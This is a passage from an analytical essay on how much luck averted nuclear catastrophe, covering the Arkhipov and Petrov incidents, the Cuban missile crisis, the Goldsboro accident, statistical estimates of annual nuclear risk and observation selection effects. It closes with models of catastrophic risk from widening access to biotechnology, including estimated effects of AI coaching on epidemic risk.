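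The National Security Archive (2022) relies on Ketov's account of what happened next. Savitsky thought war had begun and tried to go below, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. In Ketov's version, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* instead quotes Leonenko relaying an order to prepare to fire.

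The historian Sergey Radchenko, interviewed in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), finds the evidence unconvincing because it is all oral history. He had hoped that files released by the Russian defence ministry in 2022 would mention the incident, but they did not. The commanders' own draft report from December 1962 does not mention it either. The National Security Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep it secret, but they might also have left it out because little had happened. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, report that the other captains did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

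It is also unclear what else could have prevented Savitsky from launching the torpedo. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Soviet nuclear weapons did not yet have devices to block unauthorised use, and crews had custody of naval weapons once they were on board. The National Security Archive (2012) writes that the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine. But a security officer on another submarine, B-130, told its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, that nobody could arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. Peace News says Savitsky needed the consent of both Arkhipov and the political officer. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) adds that the political officer agreed, that his approval and the captain's would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov was on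 board by coincidence.

The other submarines provide a rough test of whether another officer in Arkhipov's place would have acted as he did. American forces hunted three of the four until they surfaced, in similar heat and with similarly poor communications, and none fired. Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, but he did so to impress the political officer, and told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it "because we would go up with it if we did". If these captains were typical, Savitsky's loss of control was more unusual than Arkhipov's calm, and most senior officers in Arkhipov's place would probably have tried to stop Savitsky.

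Arkhipov's effect should be judged against a B-59 with no chief of staff aboard, rather than one with another calm officer of his rank. Four submarines shared one chief of staff, so if he had sailed on a different one, nobody on B-59 would have held his position. Savitsky might still have realised his mistake once his eyes recovered, or the torpedo crew might have hesitated. If they had fired, the damage would have been very hard to undo. The American carriers had nuclear depth charges on board, and Burr and Blanton think the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons. Even then, a wider nuclear war was not certain, because neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted one. If Ketov's account is roughly right, Arkhipov may have mattered a great deal, though much of the credit would go to luck, since he happened to be aboard and a signals officer happened to be blocking the stairs.

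### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command of the bunker south of Moscow that received the warnings, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he did so because he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage rather than five missiles, because he distrusted the new satellites, and because ground radar showed nothing unusual.

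Radchenko considers the evidence for Petrov's story a little unreliable as well. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) and sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account. A semi-official history also records a serious false alarm that year, though it gives the date as July, and reports that the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer.

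Podvig disputes the claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Petrov did not decide whether to launch anything. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, which had at least three levels above the satellite centre: the headquarters of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that somebody at one of these levels would have recognised the alarm as false.

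If they had all believed it, the General Staff would have called the country's leaders, probably including the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. In peacetime the missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order. The leaders could have issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for sending a launch order, but the General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Soviet planners expected to have enough missiles left after an attack to retaliate, so they had little reason to launch on a warning alone. Since no American missiles were coming, there would have been no explosions.

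Suppose, for illustration, that half of all duty officers would have confirmed the alarm, and that each of the three higher levels had an 80 per cent chance of rejecting it. If those levels judged independently, the probability of a replacement officer's mistake reaching the leaders would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4 per cent. If they all trusted the same faulty data, they might all be wrong together, and the probability would rise to 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent. A launch would still have required the leaders to order it without waiting for an explosion.

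This makes Petrov less important, but not unimportant. Chatham House credits him with calming a situation that could have led to the preliminary command. That command would have put the forces in a more dangerous state during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, and Podvig writes that the threshold for giving it was not very high. Podvig also had to rely largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories to describe the procedures, because hardly any documents on Soviet accidents are available. Leaders who believed that hundreds of missiles were coming might not have followed the plan.

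Petrov later said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. If so, another officer might well have confirmed the alarm. But false alarms were common, and other officers had dealt with them without starting a war.

### Persons and the institutions around them

In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) argue that individuals were decisive. They list 13 incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002 and conclude that individual judgement, often in breach of protocol, "saved the day" on several occasions. On this view, deterrence and good procedures deserve less credit for the absence of nuclear war than they usually get.

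However, armed forces do not choose people for these posts at random. The Soviet navy put experienced officers in charge of its submarines, and the air defence forces assigned Petrov, an engineer who knew the satellites' faults, to judge their warnings. Organisations also decide how many people must agree before anyone can fire a weapon. If most of the officers they select and train would have shown the same restraint, much of the credit belongs to the organisation, even when a single officer made the decision.

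Stories of heroes tend to overstate what one person did. They focus on the moment when one person's decision seems to settle the outcome, and leave out the safeguards that would have come afterwards. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm and a general had rejected it an hour later, few people would have heard of either of them. The stories also become exaggerated with retelling, especially when they rest on decades-old memories. They omit people who did the right thing in less dramatic circumstances, such as the other submarine captains, even though those people's actions are the best evidence of how a replacement would have behaved.

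Rules alone cannot explain the restraint either, because somebody had to decide which rule applied. B-59's battle instructions allowed the captain to use conventional weapons without orders if somebody attacked the submarine. Arkhipov explained that the decision therefore depended on whether an aircraft attacked the submarine when it fired and missed on purpose. A captain could have started a battle while obeying these instructions. Similarly, in Petrov's case, the designers of the satellite system were proud that a computer, not a person, assessed each warning, so an officer who trusted it as they intended would have confirmed the alarm.

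Institutions also created some of the dangers that individuals had to deal with. The Soviet navy sent nuclear torpedoes to the Caribbean in submarines that had unreliable communications and were so hot that sailors fainted. The US government sent Moscow a notice explaining the small explosive charges its ships would use to signal submarines to surface, but the Soviet captains later said they never received it. Peace News, following the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that B-59 did get the message. Either way, the crew could hardly distinguish the practice charges from real ones.

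How much a duty officer matters therefore depends on what the organisation does with the officer's report. Petrov had several levels of command above him, and under Soviet doctrine leaders were to wait for explosions before launching. According to Podvig, the American system was ready to launch on warning, which would have left much less time to correct a mistake. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has mentioned launching on reliable data about an attack, but Podvig suspects that the actual procedures have changed little because the reasons for waiting are still valid. If he is wrong, a Russian officer who made the mistake Petrov avoided would have fewer superiors to catch it.

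## Judging how much was luck

### What 81 clean years can prove

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945, but historians may never agree on how much Arkhipov and Petrov contributed to that.

A record like this cannot show that the risk was zero, but it can rule out high risks. The simplest method assumes that every year had the same unknown probability p of nuclear use. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before anyone looks at the record. Each value then gains or loses weight according to how well it fits 81 years without nuclear use. The weighted average is:

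p = 1/(81 + 2) ≈ 1.2 per cent a year

The method also gives an upper bound, a value that p has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding:

(1 − p)^82 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.6 per cent a year

These figures are not very reassuring, because the same method gives only about a 50 per cent chance of another 81 years without nuclear use.

One can also work in the other direction, by assuming a hazard rate and asking how lucky the record was.

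| Hazard rate per year | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

A clean record took little luck if the hazard was 0.1 per cent a year, and a lot if it was 3 per cent. A hazard of 10 per cent is almost impossible to reconcile with that record. But a clean record is only about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, so it is weak evidence that the risk is the smaller of the two.

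The estimate of 1.2 per cent depends on some debatable choices. It leaves out Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and counting 1945 as a year of nuclear use doubles it to 2.4 per cent. Switching to the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to values close to 0 or 1, halves the original estimate to 0.6 per cent.

The assumption of a constant hazard is harder to defend. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Martin Hellman suggests that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021. If so, the average is a poor guide to any particular year, because most years were much safer and a few were much more dangerous.

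### Hellman's teetering coin

Near misses, incidents that might have led to a nuclear explosion or nuclear war but did not, offer some further evidence. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. If the coin has always landed on tails but sometimes teetered on its edge first, heads is probably more likely than the results alone suggest.

Hellman uses the supersonic airliner Concorde to show that an accident record alone can hide danger. Concorde flew for 24 years without a fatal accident before one crashed in July 2000. It had made so few flights that this single crash changed it from statistically the safest airliner to the most dangerous. A tyre had burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. Concorde's tyres had already been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures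 had pierced a fuel tank. Anyone who had studied these partial failures could have seen the danger before the crash.

Hellman uses similar reasoning to estimate the risk of a major nuclear war at roughly 1 per cent a year. A risk of 10 per cent seems too high, because the world would probably not have survived this long. A risk of 0.1 per cent seems too low, because it implies that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. At the past rate of one major crisis in 66 years, that period would include about 15 crises like the one over Cuba, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

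It is much harder to estimate probabilities for people than for tyres. In 1999 a British general at Pristina airport in Kosovo refused an American general's order because he feared it would start a fight with Russian troops. Hellman's first rough estimate is a 50 per cent chance that another officer in the British general's place would have thought the risk worth taking, since one of the two generals did. But the incident became famous only because they disagreed, so the two are not a fair sample of generals.

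The conclusion depends heavily on such guesses. Suppose there have been ten near misses. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of surviving all ten was 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, so survival would have been the normal result. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of surviving all ten was 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, and survival would have been fairly lucky.

Finding more near misses does little to settle how much was luck, because a longer list makes near misses look more common but each one less dangerous, and these effects almost cancel out. With a uniform prior, ten incidents without a war imply a 1/12 chance of war per incident. Ten incidents in 81 years is 0.12 a year, so the annual hazard is about 1.0 per cent. With 60 incidents, the chance per incident falls to 1/62, but incidents are six times as frequent, so the annual hazard is about 1.2 per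 cent.

The political scientist Andrew Bennett hopes that a more complete list of close calls would help establish a lower bound on nuclear risk, because there have presumably been more than the public knows about. The list would certainly give a lower bound on the number of incidents. To set a lower bound on the risk of war, researchers would also need independent evidence of how close those incidents came to causing one.

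### How close the near misses came

Many people who think the world has been lucky cite the 13 incidents that Lewis and colleagues collected. Lewis and colleagues' main finding is that inadvertent nuclear use is more likely than was widely believed, though they do not give a number. The incidents are not 13 separate tests, because four of them date from October and November 1962, and one cautious leader or one piece of good fortune may account for several.

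Secrecy could distort the list in the other direction. Lewis and colleagues warn that the known incidents may be only a small part of the total. They also note that the United States and Britain have revealed more than other nuclear states, so a long list of American incidents does not prove that American forces were the most careless.

Pelopidas, who worked on that study, has tried to be more exact about luck. *The nuclear gamble*, a CORDIS article about his EU-funded research project, reports that his team studied incidents in which factors beyond human control, such as technical failures and violations of protocol, averted a catastrophe. Nobody chooses a technical failure, but an officer who disobeys an order controls that choice even if the government does not, so violations are less clearly beyond human control.

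If luck of this kind prevented even one explosion, deterrence cannot explain the whole record, as Pelopidas concludes. Pelopidas (2017) argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. A leader who takes credit for a lucky escape may run larger risks in the next crisis. But knowing that luck mattered in one incident does not tell us how likely a disaster was.

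Some scholars think nobody should try to calculate how much was luck. In a review of research on nuclear luck, *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos (2025) criticises earlier authors for treating luck as a measurable risk when it is by nature unpredictable. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, similarly distinguishes risk, where one can assign odds, from uncertainty, where there is no sound basis for them. Yet he also finds "not unreasonable" the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate that the chance of a large-scale nuclear war is around 0.35 per cent a year. A government deciding how much to spend on safer warning systems needs at least a rough range, and it will act on some estimate even if nobody writes one down.

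Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, denies that luck explains the record. He reviewed 37 known episodes, including 12 technical incidents, and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible and careful.

Tertrais, like Lewis and colleagues, found that careful people kept incidents from getting worse, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest. They disagree about whether anyone can rely on that care. The answer depends on how other people in the same posts would have behaved, and the evidence on that differs from case to case, so neither luck nor prudence seems to explain all of them.

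In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) cite this disagreement as a reason not to give any probability. They compiled 60 historical incidents, perhaps the largest such collection at the time, and built a model with 14 ways in which a nuclear war could begin. In the model's two main branches, a state either deliberately strikes first or retaliates because it wrongly believes that it is under nuclear attack.

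Their model also gives "close" a more precise meaning. At any moment a state has some inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises with tension and false alarms, and it will use them only if that inclination crosses a threshold. The threshold depends on factors such as leaders' attitudes and whether conventional weapons could do the same job. A near miss is a moment when the gap between inclination and threshold became small. Historians can sometimes tell that tension was high, but rarely where the threshold was. In one account of B-59, the captain's inclination crossed his threshold and Arkhipov stopped him, while in another his inclination never crossed it.

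If each of the 60 incidents had carried a 10 per cent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 0.2 per cent. Most of them must therefore have carried a risk well below 10 per cent, although a few could still have been very dangerous.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best test of these views, because researchers have studied it more closely than any other. American nuclear missiles had become operational in Turkey that spring. The Soviet Union then secretly sent missiles to Cuba, partly in response and partly to prevent an American invasion of the island.

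Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October. He and most of his advisers at first wanted to bomb them and then invade. Under pressure from Kennedy, newspapers held back the story for a week. In that time he changed his mind and chose a naval blockade, which he announced on television on 22 October. His staff had also drafted a speech announcing that air strikes had taken place.

On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane got lost over the Arctic and flew deep into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters took off to protect it. Because of the crisis, the American fighters' only air-to-air missiles had nuclear warheads. The U-2 left Soviet airspace before the two groups of fighters met.

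About an hour after that plane strayed into Soviet airspace, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any missile site that did this, but Kennedy did not order the attack. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy promised not to invade and privately agreed to remove the American missiles from Turkey.

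Some of this was judgement and some was luck. Kennedy chose not to retaliate for the pilot's death, and Khrushchev chose to withdraw the missiles. Neither controlled the U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace, and no policy ensured that it would leave in time.

The decision not to invade Cuba is harder to classify. Soviet troops there had short-range nuclear weapons for repelling an attack, but Americans did not learn this until 1992. McNamara later said that an invasion force would almost surely have met nuclear fire and that the United States would have had to respond with nuclear weapons. Kennedy had good reasons to avoid an invasion, but he did not know that the Soviet troops had these weapons, which was the best reason.

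Katzenstein finds that standard theories predict this behaviour poorly. The United States had 17 times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, which should have deterred Khrushchev from sending the missiles and encouraged Kennedy to take larger risks. If fear and stress had made the leaders irrational, one of them might have struck first. Instead, both came to see accidental war as a common threat. This fits Tertrais's finding that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have mostly been careful. The economist Thomas Schelling went further, arguing that rivals always become more careful as they approach the brink and that decisions, not accidents, cause nuclear wars. But a lost pilot can create danger before even careful leaders learn of it.

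The people involved disagreed widely about the odds. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon said he and his colleagues had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at 1 in 100. Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, though he may have meant any war with the Soviet Union.

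The peaceful ending does little to show whether Bundy or Kennedy was right. Bundy put the chance of a peaceful ending at 99 per cent, and Kennedy put it at 50 to 67 per cent. Someone who initially found their estimates equally plausible should therefore raise their belief in Bundy's from 50 per cent to only 60 to 66 per cent.

Hellman's estimate for the future depends on the same disagreement. If each of 15 future crises had a 1 in 100 chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be 86 per cent, and an annual hazard below 0.1 per cent would be quite believable. If each had a 1 in 3 chance, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be about 0.2 per cent.

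Neither Bundy nor Kennedy knew about the short-range weapons in Cuba when he gave his estimate. That makes Bundy's 1 in 100 look too low, because Kennedy had at first preferred to invade. Kennedy's figure may be too high, since he repeatedly refused to escalate and Khrushchev was looking for a way out. Even a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war would mean the world survived its worst crisis partly by luck, though survival was still by far the most likely outcome.

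### A broken bomber over North Carolina

Weapons accidents are a different test, because engineers can examine the parts afterwards. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb's parachute opened, and it went through most of its arming steps as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. A single switch, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. The other bomb fell without a parachute and broke apart in a muddy field.

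This outcome was only partly luck. Engineers had included the switch so that a bomb would not explode unless the crew armed it, and it worked. But several other safeguards failed together, because the break-up of the aircraft affected them much as a deliberate drop would have. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded that an electrical short during the break-up could plausibly have set off a bomb of this type, and that such bombs were not safe enough to carry on airborne alert.

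The US Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of a nuclear explosion is 1/34, or about 3 per cent, per accident. This average means little because the weapons differed so much, and some had no nuclear core on board.

The American armed forces set targets for this risk. Lewis and colleagues, drawing on the journalist Eric Schlosser, report that in 1955 the Army considered a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 acceptable for an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion in the United States. For the less powerful atomic bombs it accepted 1 in 125 a year, or nearly 8 per cent over ten years. In 1957 another military study set a stricter standard for hydrogen bombs of less than 1 in 10 million over each weapon's ten-year life. If all of the roughly 31,000 American warheads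 of 1967 had only just met that standard, the chance of at least one explosion in ten years would have been about 0.3 per cent. The Goldsboro accident, in which a single switch prevented a bomb from exploding, makes it doubtful that all of them met it.

A nuclear explosion in North Carolina would have been a disaster, but it might not have started a war. For that, the American government would have had to mistake it for a Soviet attack and retaliate before learning that one of its own bombers had crashed nearby. Baum and colleagues therefore count an accidental explosion as a route to nuclear war only if it leads one state to attack another.

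### Whether accidents have become less likely

The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air in 1968, after another B-52 crashed in Greenland. That removed one source of accidents, and some evidence suggests that the danger from false alarms and misunderstandings has also fallen. In *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford (2022) counts ten incidents that had a real chance of causing an accidental nuclear exchange. They were most frequent in the 1960s, and none has occurred since 1995.

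Wildeford gave several reasons for the decline. Many of the incidents began when computers misidentified weather or other harmless events as missiles, and newer systems should do so less often. There are also far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, and relations between the great powers improved after the Cold War, although Wildeford thought they might be worsening again.

Luck could hardly explain such a long gap. There were ten incidents in the 50 years before 1995, or one every five years on average. At that rate, the chance of none in the 27 years up to 2022 would have been less than 1 per cent.

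A better objection is that some incidents may still be secret. The United States often keeps documents classified for 25 years, and other countries are less open. According to a reply to Wildeford's post, six of the ten incidents were mainly American, three were mainly Soviet or Russian, and one involved both countries. It would be surprising if the seven other nuclear states had never had one. If only a quarter of recent incidents had become public, the chance of hearing about none in 27 years would rise to about 26 per cent, even if incidents had not become rarer.

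Another reply is that China was adopting a policy of launching on warning of an attack, before it has landed. A third country could then launch because of a false alarm, and new systems may be less reliable at first. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and Pakistan did not retaliate, but the incident shows that serious mistakes between nuclear states did not end in 1995.

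Wildeford estimated a 28 per cent chance of another incident between 2022 and 2032, and about a 5 per cent chance that any such incident would lead to a nuclear exchange. Multiplying these gives a 1.4 per cent chance of an exchange caused by an incident that decade, which Wildeford put at roughly 2 per cent. Wildeford's estimate for nuclear exchanges of every kind was 6 per cent, so most of the estimated risk came from deliberate use, which better radar and computers do little to prevent.

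Gavin also thinks the danger has fallen, and says the Cuban crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war. That seems too optimistic about 1983, but the risk of accidents has probably fallen in the United States and Russia. There is not enough evidence to tell whether it has fallen in the other nuclear states.

### Why only survivors can count the years

Wildeford reached the figure of 5 per cent by first assuming a 10 per cent chance that each incident would lead to war, then lowering it because ten incidents had passed without one. One critic replied that the figure should be higher because nobody would be around to count incidents in a world that nuclear war had destroyed. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

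Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, began the best-known exchange on this problem with his 2020 post *How good is humanity at coordination?* He had noticed that people who thought humanity had handled nuclear weapons badly also tended to think AI was more dangerous. He wrote the post as a conversation between himself and an optimist. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that he mostly agreed with the optimist.

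The optimist distrusts dramatic stories about the Cold War and prefers questions that people could have bet on in 1945, such as how many nuclear weapons anyone would fire in the next fifty years. The answer was none, so a pessimist would have lost that bet. Shlegeris concedes this but thinks he would have won many others, such as one on whether a country would build a doomsday machine. He might have given a 30 per cent chance to none being fired, which is not a terrible forecast. He suspects that he would have given 30 per cent to several reckless acts to which the optimist would have given only 5 per cent.

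Under this scoring, a few reckless acts could outweigh the clean record. If the optimist gave the clean record a 90 per cent chance, the fact that it happened favours the optimist by 3 to 1. Each reckless act that happened favours Shlegeris by 6 to 1. But nobody wrote down these forecasts in 1945, and it is easy to remember only the ones you would have got right. A commenter listed some that Shlegeris would have got wrong, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the limits on missiles and South Africa's disarmament.

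Shah argues that the absence of really bad failures implies that some filter makes them unlikely, even if nobody knows what it is. Another participant replied that the selection effect could be that filter, since people who died in a catastrophe could not observe anything. How much this weakens Shah's argument depends on how people should reason about their own existence.

A commenter worked through an example. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that humans are relatively competent with dangerous technology and a 50 per cent chance that they are not, with these results:

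| Outcome | If humans are competent | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone survives | 70 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Only 5 per cent survive | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Everyone dies | 10 per cent | 70 per cent |

The example assumes that many worlds exist and that the outcomes occur in these proportions. It can be illustrated with 100 worlds of 100 people each. If humans are competent, 7,000 survivors live in undamaged worlds, compared with 1,000 if they are not. In both cases, 100 survivors live in ruined worlds.

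Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. If humans are competent, 98.6 per cent of survivors live in an undamaged world, compared with 90.9 per cent if humans are not. Since nearly all survivors see an undamaged world in either case, seeing one is weak evidence of competence and raises belief in it only from 50 to about 52 per cent.

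Under the self-indication assumption, people reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. Their existence is then evidence for any hypothesis on which more people exist. Undamaged worlds contain 7,000 people if humans are competent and 1,000 if they are not. Those odds of 7 to 1 raise belief in competence to 87.5 per cent. Someone unaware of the selection effect would get the same answer by comparing 70 per cent with 10 per cent.

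Both rules have awkward consequences. The self-sampling assumption gives 52 per cent only if the count is limited to people alive after the danger has passed. If it includes everyone who has ever lived, with about 14 people in the past for each one alive today, this assumption also gives 87 per cent, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one group to the other. Critics of the self-indication assumption object that it makes people almost certain of any theory that predicts enough observers, before they examine any other evidence.

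Another participant doubted that survivors from many worlds should all count at once. With only one world, and given that somebody survived, the chance that everyone did is 7/9 if humans are competent and 1/3 if they are not. Observing that everyone survived therefore raises belief in competence to 70 per cent.

Shah's reply avoids most of this dispute. No accident has killed 10 per cent of humanity either, and such a disaster would have left 90 per cent of the witnesses alive. The selection effect can hide disasters that kill nearly everyone, but hardly smaller ones. If the middle outcome in the example left 90 per cent of people alive instead of 5 per cent, belief in competence would rise to about 69 per cent even under the self-sampling assumption. Shah accepts that his argument is much weaker if most dangers are all-or-nothing. He also applies it mainly to accidents, because everyone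 wants to prevent those. Some people may want a war, and the Second World War killed about 2 per cent of humanity.

Most possible nuclear disasters would leave survivors. A war in 1950, when there were only a few hundred bombs, would have left most people alive to record it. So would an explosion at Goldsboro or a single torpedo fired by a submarine. The selection effect therefore cannot explain why none of these happened.

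The effect on the estimated hazard is therefore modest. The clean record is about 5.2 times as likely under a hazard of 1 per cent a year as under one of 3 per cent. If any nuclear war would have killed half of humanity, the self-sampling assumption reduces this ratio to about 3.9. One commenter reported that Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, had similarly concluded from near-miss statistics that the correction changes the estimated risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two. By comparison, Bundy's and Kennedy's estimates for a single crisis differ by a factor of at least 33.

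## Calculating what population and wider access do to the risk

The risk of nuclear war has so far depended on a few governments. The philosopher Torres (2016), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considers what would happen if many private people could do as much damage. Suppose that 500 people each have a button that would destroy civilisation, and that each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that nobody presses one in a decade is:

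0.99^500 ≈ 0.7 per cent

Disaster within ten years is therefore more than 99 per cent likely, and half of all such worlds would be destroyed in less than a year and a half. Yet the 500 people with buttons make up only 0.000005 per cent of a population of 10 billion, and none of them means any harm or is especially careless. Hellman's estimate of the risk of a major nuclear war is about ten times the risk from any one of them. If only five people had buttons, the chance of disaster would be about 5 per cent per decade.

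### Sotos's model of many independent actors

The physician John Sotos built a general model of this problem, in which the danger is a biotechnology that one person could use to end civilisation. E is the number of people with access to it, and P is the chance that any one of them triggers the disaster in a given year. One person fails to trigger it in one year with a probability of 1 − P. If everyone acts independently, these chances multiply across people as well as years, so the chance that civilisation survives y years is:

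survival = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting survival to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time:

median = ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

The approximation works because ln(1 − P) is close to −P when P is small. For E, Sotos used 179,765, the number of genetics authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

| P, each person's chance per year | Risk to civilisation per year | Median survival |
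|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 16 per cent | about 4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.8 per cent | about 39 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.2 per cent | about 386 years |

A population with a P of one in 10 million would probably be gone within a lifetime, while one with a P of one in 100 million would probably last for centuries, yet no psychologist could tell the two populations apart.

Sotos offers the model as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has found signs of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. After 80 medians, only 0.5^80 of civilisations would remain, or about one in 10^24. Cooper had already simulated a similar process in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), which argues that any society able to build rockets will soon use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that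 kills everyone. The lack of signs of other civilisations is weak evidence for this, because it has many other possible explanations, including that life is rare.

The human record is slightly more useful. If 179,765 people had already had the means to end civilisation for 25 years, the chance of surviving those years would have been about 1 per cent with a P of one in a million. A P that high is hard to believe unless the means do not yet exist. The chance would have been 64 per cent with a P of one in 10 million, and 96 per cent with one in 100 million. As with nuclear war, a record without catastrophe can rule out the highest estimates but is little help in choosing among the rest.

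### Population and access

E combines two quantities that are easy to confuse:

E = population × share of people with access

If the world's population grows from 8 to 10 billion and the share with access stays the same, E rises by a quarter. With a P of one in 10 million, the median falls from 39 years to 31. If the population instead stays at 8 billion but an easier method lets a thousand times as many people use the technology, about 2 per cent of humanity would have access, and the median would fall from 39 years to two weeks.

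Population hardly matters for weapons that only states can build. The world has more than three times as many people as in 1945, but the number of nuclear states has depended on political decisions and on access to plutonium and enriched uranium. Israel, with about 10 million people, has nuclear weapons, while Indonesia, with more than 280 million, does not. Population growth matters more for weapons that individuals could use, though a modest change in access would still outweigh it. The formula also ignores the additional doctors and scientists in a larger population who might develop defences.

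Access is unlikely to stay constant either. Suppose that E grows smoothly at a rate g, and that M is the median at today's level of access. The risk then accumulates faster each year, and the median becomes:

median with growth = ln(1 + g × M) / g

| Growth in E per year | If the median is 600 years today | If the median is 6,000 years today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 years | 6,000 years |
| 1 per cent | 195 years | 411 years |
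| 5 per cent | 69 years | 114 years |
| 10 per cent | 41 years | 64 years |

At 1 per cent growth, a median of 600 years shrinks to about 195. A world that starts out ten times safer lasts only about twice as long, so even a large error in the estimate of P changes the median by a much smaller factor. The growth of access matters more. A defence that stopped nine attacks in ten would move the median from the first column to the second, a gain of about 45 years at 5 per cent growth.

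If the risk instead starts at the same level but falls by 1 per cent a year, its total over all future time is finite, and the chance of never suffering the disaster is about 89 per cent. Sotos's model predicts eventual ruin because it assumes a constant risk, which the mathematics does not require. Whether richer societies would spend enough on safety to reduce the risk is a separate question.

### Testing E, success and independence

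Sotos's count of people with access, 179,765, is an obvious weakness, because many authors in genetics analyse data or treat patients and have never made a virus. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus for an attack, with a 90 per cent range of 23,000 to 405,000. That is about half of Sotos's figure, which is therefore too high, but not absurd, as a count of people who could start some kind of epidemic. It is probably far too high as a count of people who could end civilisation. As far as anyone knows, nobody can make a pathogen that could do that today, in which case E is zero and the model describes a possible future.

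Sotos's model also treats success as certain once somebody triggers the disaster. Righetti estimates each step separately. In any year, the share of people who would try to make a virus ranges from about 0.3 in a million among biologists with laboratory doctorates to 0.01 in a million among people without a science degree. An attack that reaches the release stage has about a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic. Together, these figures give a 0.15 per cent annual chance of an epidemic caused by an individual or a very small group. Divided among 89,000 people, that is about 1 in 60 million each, which is within the range Sotos considered.

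But the two events are very different in size. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, and the upper figure is 10 million, less than a hundredth of Bostrom's threshold for a catastrophe for civilisation. Vaccines, quarantine and distance would all limit the damage, but Sotos's formula accounts for them only if P does.

Righetti then estimated what would happen if AI systems coached people through laboratory work and planning, and this raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus such as influenza by ten percentage points.

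| | Before such coaching | With such coaching and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15 per cent | 1.05 per cent |
| Median wait for an epidemic | about 460 years | about 66 years |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

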